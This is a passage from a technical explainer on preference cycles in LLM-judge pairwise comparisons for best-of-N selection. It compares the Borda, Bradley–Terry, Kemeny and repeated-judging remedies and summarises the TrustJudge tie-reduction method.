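| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, but R beats all three and wins under any sensible rule. The cycle helps R a little, because it splits the wins evenly among the wrong solutions. If X had beaten both Y and Z, its win count would have been closer to R's.

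In the next matrix, the cycle includes the correct solution:

| | R | X | Y | Z | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

R beats X, X beats Y and Y beats R, so the three tie and a random choice among them is right only a third of the time. The winner of a knockout would depend on the draw. If R met X in the first round and Y beat Z, Y would beat R in the final, but if X met Y first and R beat Z, R would beat X in the final. Both matrices have one cyclic triple out of four, so the cycle rate cannot distinguish them.

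With one correct solution and two wrong ones, pairwise verdicts can form a cycle only if the judge gets exactly one of the two comparisons involving the correct solution wrong. If the judge picks the correct solution with probability q in each of these comparisons and chooses between the wrong ones with equal probability, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q), or 21% for q = 0.7. At the same q, the chance that both wrong solutions beat the correct one is 9%, which is a worse outcome for selection but produces no cycle to detect.

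Brocai and Becker suggest that close pairs, where inconsistency is mostly harmless, become rare in mathematics when models of different skill write the solutions. But best-of-N usually draws all its candidates from one model, so pairs of equal correctness are common. Developers can't see which candidates are correct, but they can compare final answers and ignore a cycle among solutions with the same answer, since those solutions are all right or all wrong. A cycle among solutions with different answers may be harmful, unless all of them are wrong.

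Graders can give partial credit for written proofs, so one incomplete proof may deserve a higher score than another. A cycle among incomplete proofs can then affect which one is returned.

### Four remedies for one cycle

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three candidates 20 times. A beats B by 12 to 8, B beats C by 18 to 2, and C beats A by 11 to 9. The probabilities are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55, and the majority verdicts form a cycle. Four common remedies treat it differently:

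| Remedy | Result | What it assumes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores | B, A, C | Large margins are informative | Almost none |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry model | B, A, C | One strength per candidate explains the verdicts | A short calculation |
| Kemeny ranking | A, B, C | Every pair has a right order | A search over rankings |
| More verdicts per pair | The same cycle, more firmly | The cycle is due to chance | More calls to the judge |

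The Borda scores are 1.05 for A, 1.30 for B and 0.65 for C. B comes first because it beat C by a large margin, even though it narrowly lost to A.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives strengths of about 0.07 for A, 0.42 for B and −0.49 for C, the same order as the Borda scores. The model predicts that B beats A 59% of the time, but the judge preferred B only 40% of the time. It predicts that C beats A 36% of the time, but the judge preferred C 55% of the time.

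*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes how to measure what such a model leaves out by splitting the preferences into a linear part, which comes from strengths, and a cyclic part. The linear part adds up to zero around any loop of three. In log-odds, the preferences here are 0.41 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A, which add up to 2.80. The cyclic part is a third of that, 0.93, on each link. Subtracting it from the preference for A over B leaves −0.53, so the linear part puts B ahead of A, although the direct comparison favors A.

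A Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The order A, B, C contradicts 8 + 2 + 11 = 21 of the 60 verdicts, while B, C, A contradicts 23 and B, A, C contradicts 25. With only one verdict per pair, three orders would tie, each contradicting one verdict. Large pools have too many orders to check individually. Sixteen candidates have about 21 trillion, but a standard algorithm can find the best order by working through the 65,536 subsets of candidates. Much larger pools can require specialised optimisation software.

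Repeated judging helps if the cycle arose by chance. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. One verdict per pair produces a cycle 22% of the time, and taking the majority of 25 verdicts per pair reduces that to 4%. But if the true probabilities are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55 around the loop, as in the example, repetition makes a cycle more likely. The rate rises from 32% with one verdict per pair to 59% with a majority of 25 and about 83% with a majority of 101.

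### Which remedy suits right-or-wrong answers

Borda and Kemeny pick different winners here, and there is a good reason to prefer Borda for math problems. The Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order if every pair of solutions has a correct order and every verdict has the same probability of being correct. Two wrong solutions have no correct order, so the verdict between them should not count as evidence that one belongs above the other.

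Suppose instead that exactly one of the three candidates is correct, that each is equally likely to be correct beforehand, and that the judge picks it over a wrong one with probability q. Verdicts between wrong candidates are coin tosses. If candidate i has w_i wins in its 40 comparisons, the probability that it is the correct one is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{w_i}.$$

A has 21 wins, B has 26 and C has 13, so B is the most likely to be correct for any q above one half. If q is 0.6, B is about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times as likely to be correct as A.

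The result extends to any number of correct candidates. For a set S of a given size, the likelihood that S contains exactly the correct ones is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\sum_{i\in S}w_i},$$

because comparisons within the set always contribute the same total number of wins. The candidate with the most wins is then the most likely to be correct, whether or not the verdicts form a cycle. The argument does require independent errors and the same q for every mixed pair. It fails if one wrong solution is especially persuasive, but a Kemeny ranking offers no general protection against that either.

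Experiments have found little difference between the methods. Gupta and Kumar compared win rates, a Bradley–Terry fit and an exact search for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The exact search agreed with the human ranking better than win rates did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for two. Each difference amounted to the order of a single pair among eight systems.

Comparing more pairs can matter more than how the verdicts are combined. Guan and Du ran a round robin on 300 chess problems that asked for a legal move. Choosing the candidate with the most wins solved 75.7% of the problems, against 70.0% for a knockout, but took 28 match-ups per problem instead of seven. Xu and colleagues found that ranking 20 chatbots by their results against one fixed opponent was unreliable. When they changed the opponent, only 61% of the chatbots kept their place on average.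 A round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit raised the correlation with human rankings from 81.4% to 85.4%. The chatbot rankings average over hundreds of prompts, however, while best-of-N chooses among answers to a single problem.

### Removing ties with TrustJudge

Since many inconsistencies involve ties, Wang and colleagues try to avoid unnecessary ones. Their main method adds the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both presentation orders, then returns the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.70 probability of a win, 0.20 of a loss and 0.10 of a tie in one order, and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 in the other. The two verdicts disagree, so the usual rule declares a tie. The totals are 1.05, 0.65 and 0.30, so TrustJudge declares A the winner. An alternative keeps the verdict from the order in which the text has lower perplexity, meaning the model assigns its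 tokens higher probability on average.

For Llama-3.1-70B, adding probabilities reduced the share of inconsistent sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4%. On mathematics prompts, the rates for sets of four fell from 17–33% to 4–5%. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose by 1.2 points for the 70B judge and by 6.9 points for a 3B judge. That measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the human-checked verdict has a winner, so even replacing ties with guesses would raise it somewhat. The method does not remove a real cycle in the judge's preferences. Selection by Borda score can use the averaged probabilities without turning them into verdicts.

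### The same disagreement in pointwise scores

Pointwise scores don't show this kind of disagreement. In the example with three criteria, averaging gives every candidate 0.6, even though each one beats another on two of the three criteria. A pointwise reward model trained on the 60 verdicts could learn the strengths 0.07, 0.42 and −0.49, which put B clearly ahead even though the judge preferred A to B. Pointwise scores could form a cycle only if the judge scored each candidate again for every comparison.

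The disagreement also appears when the same judge both scores the candidates and compares them directly. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs, including cases where only one method gave a tie. Using expected scores on a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.9%. On mathematics prompts, the finer scoring made no difference on average for the three smaller judges, and about 19% to 20% of pairs conflicted either way.
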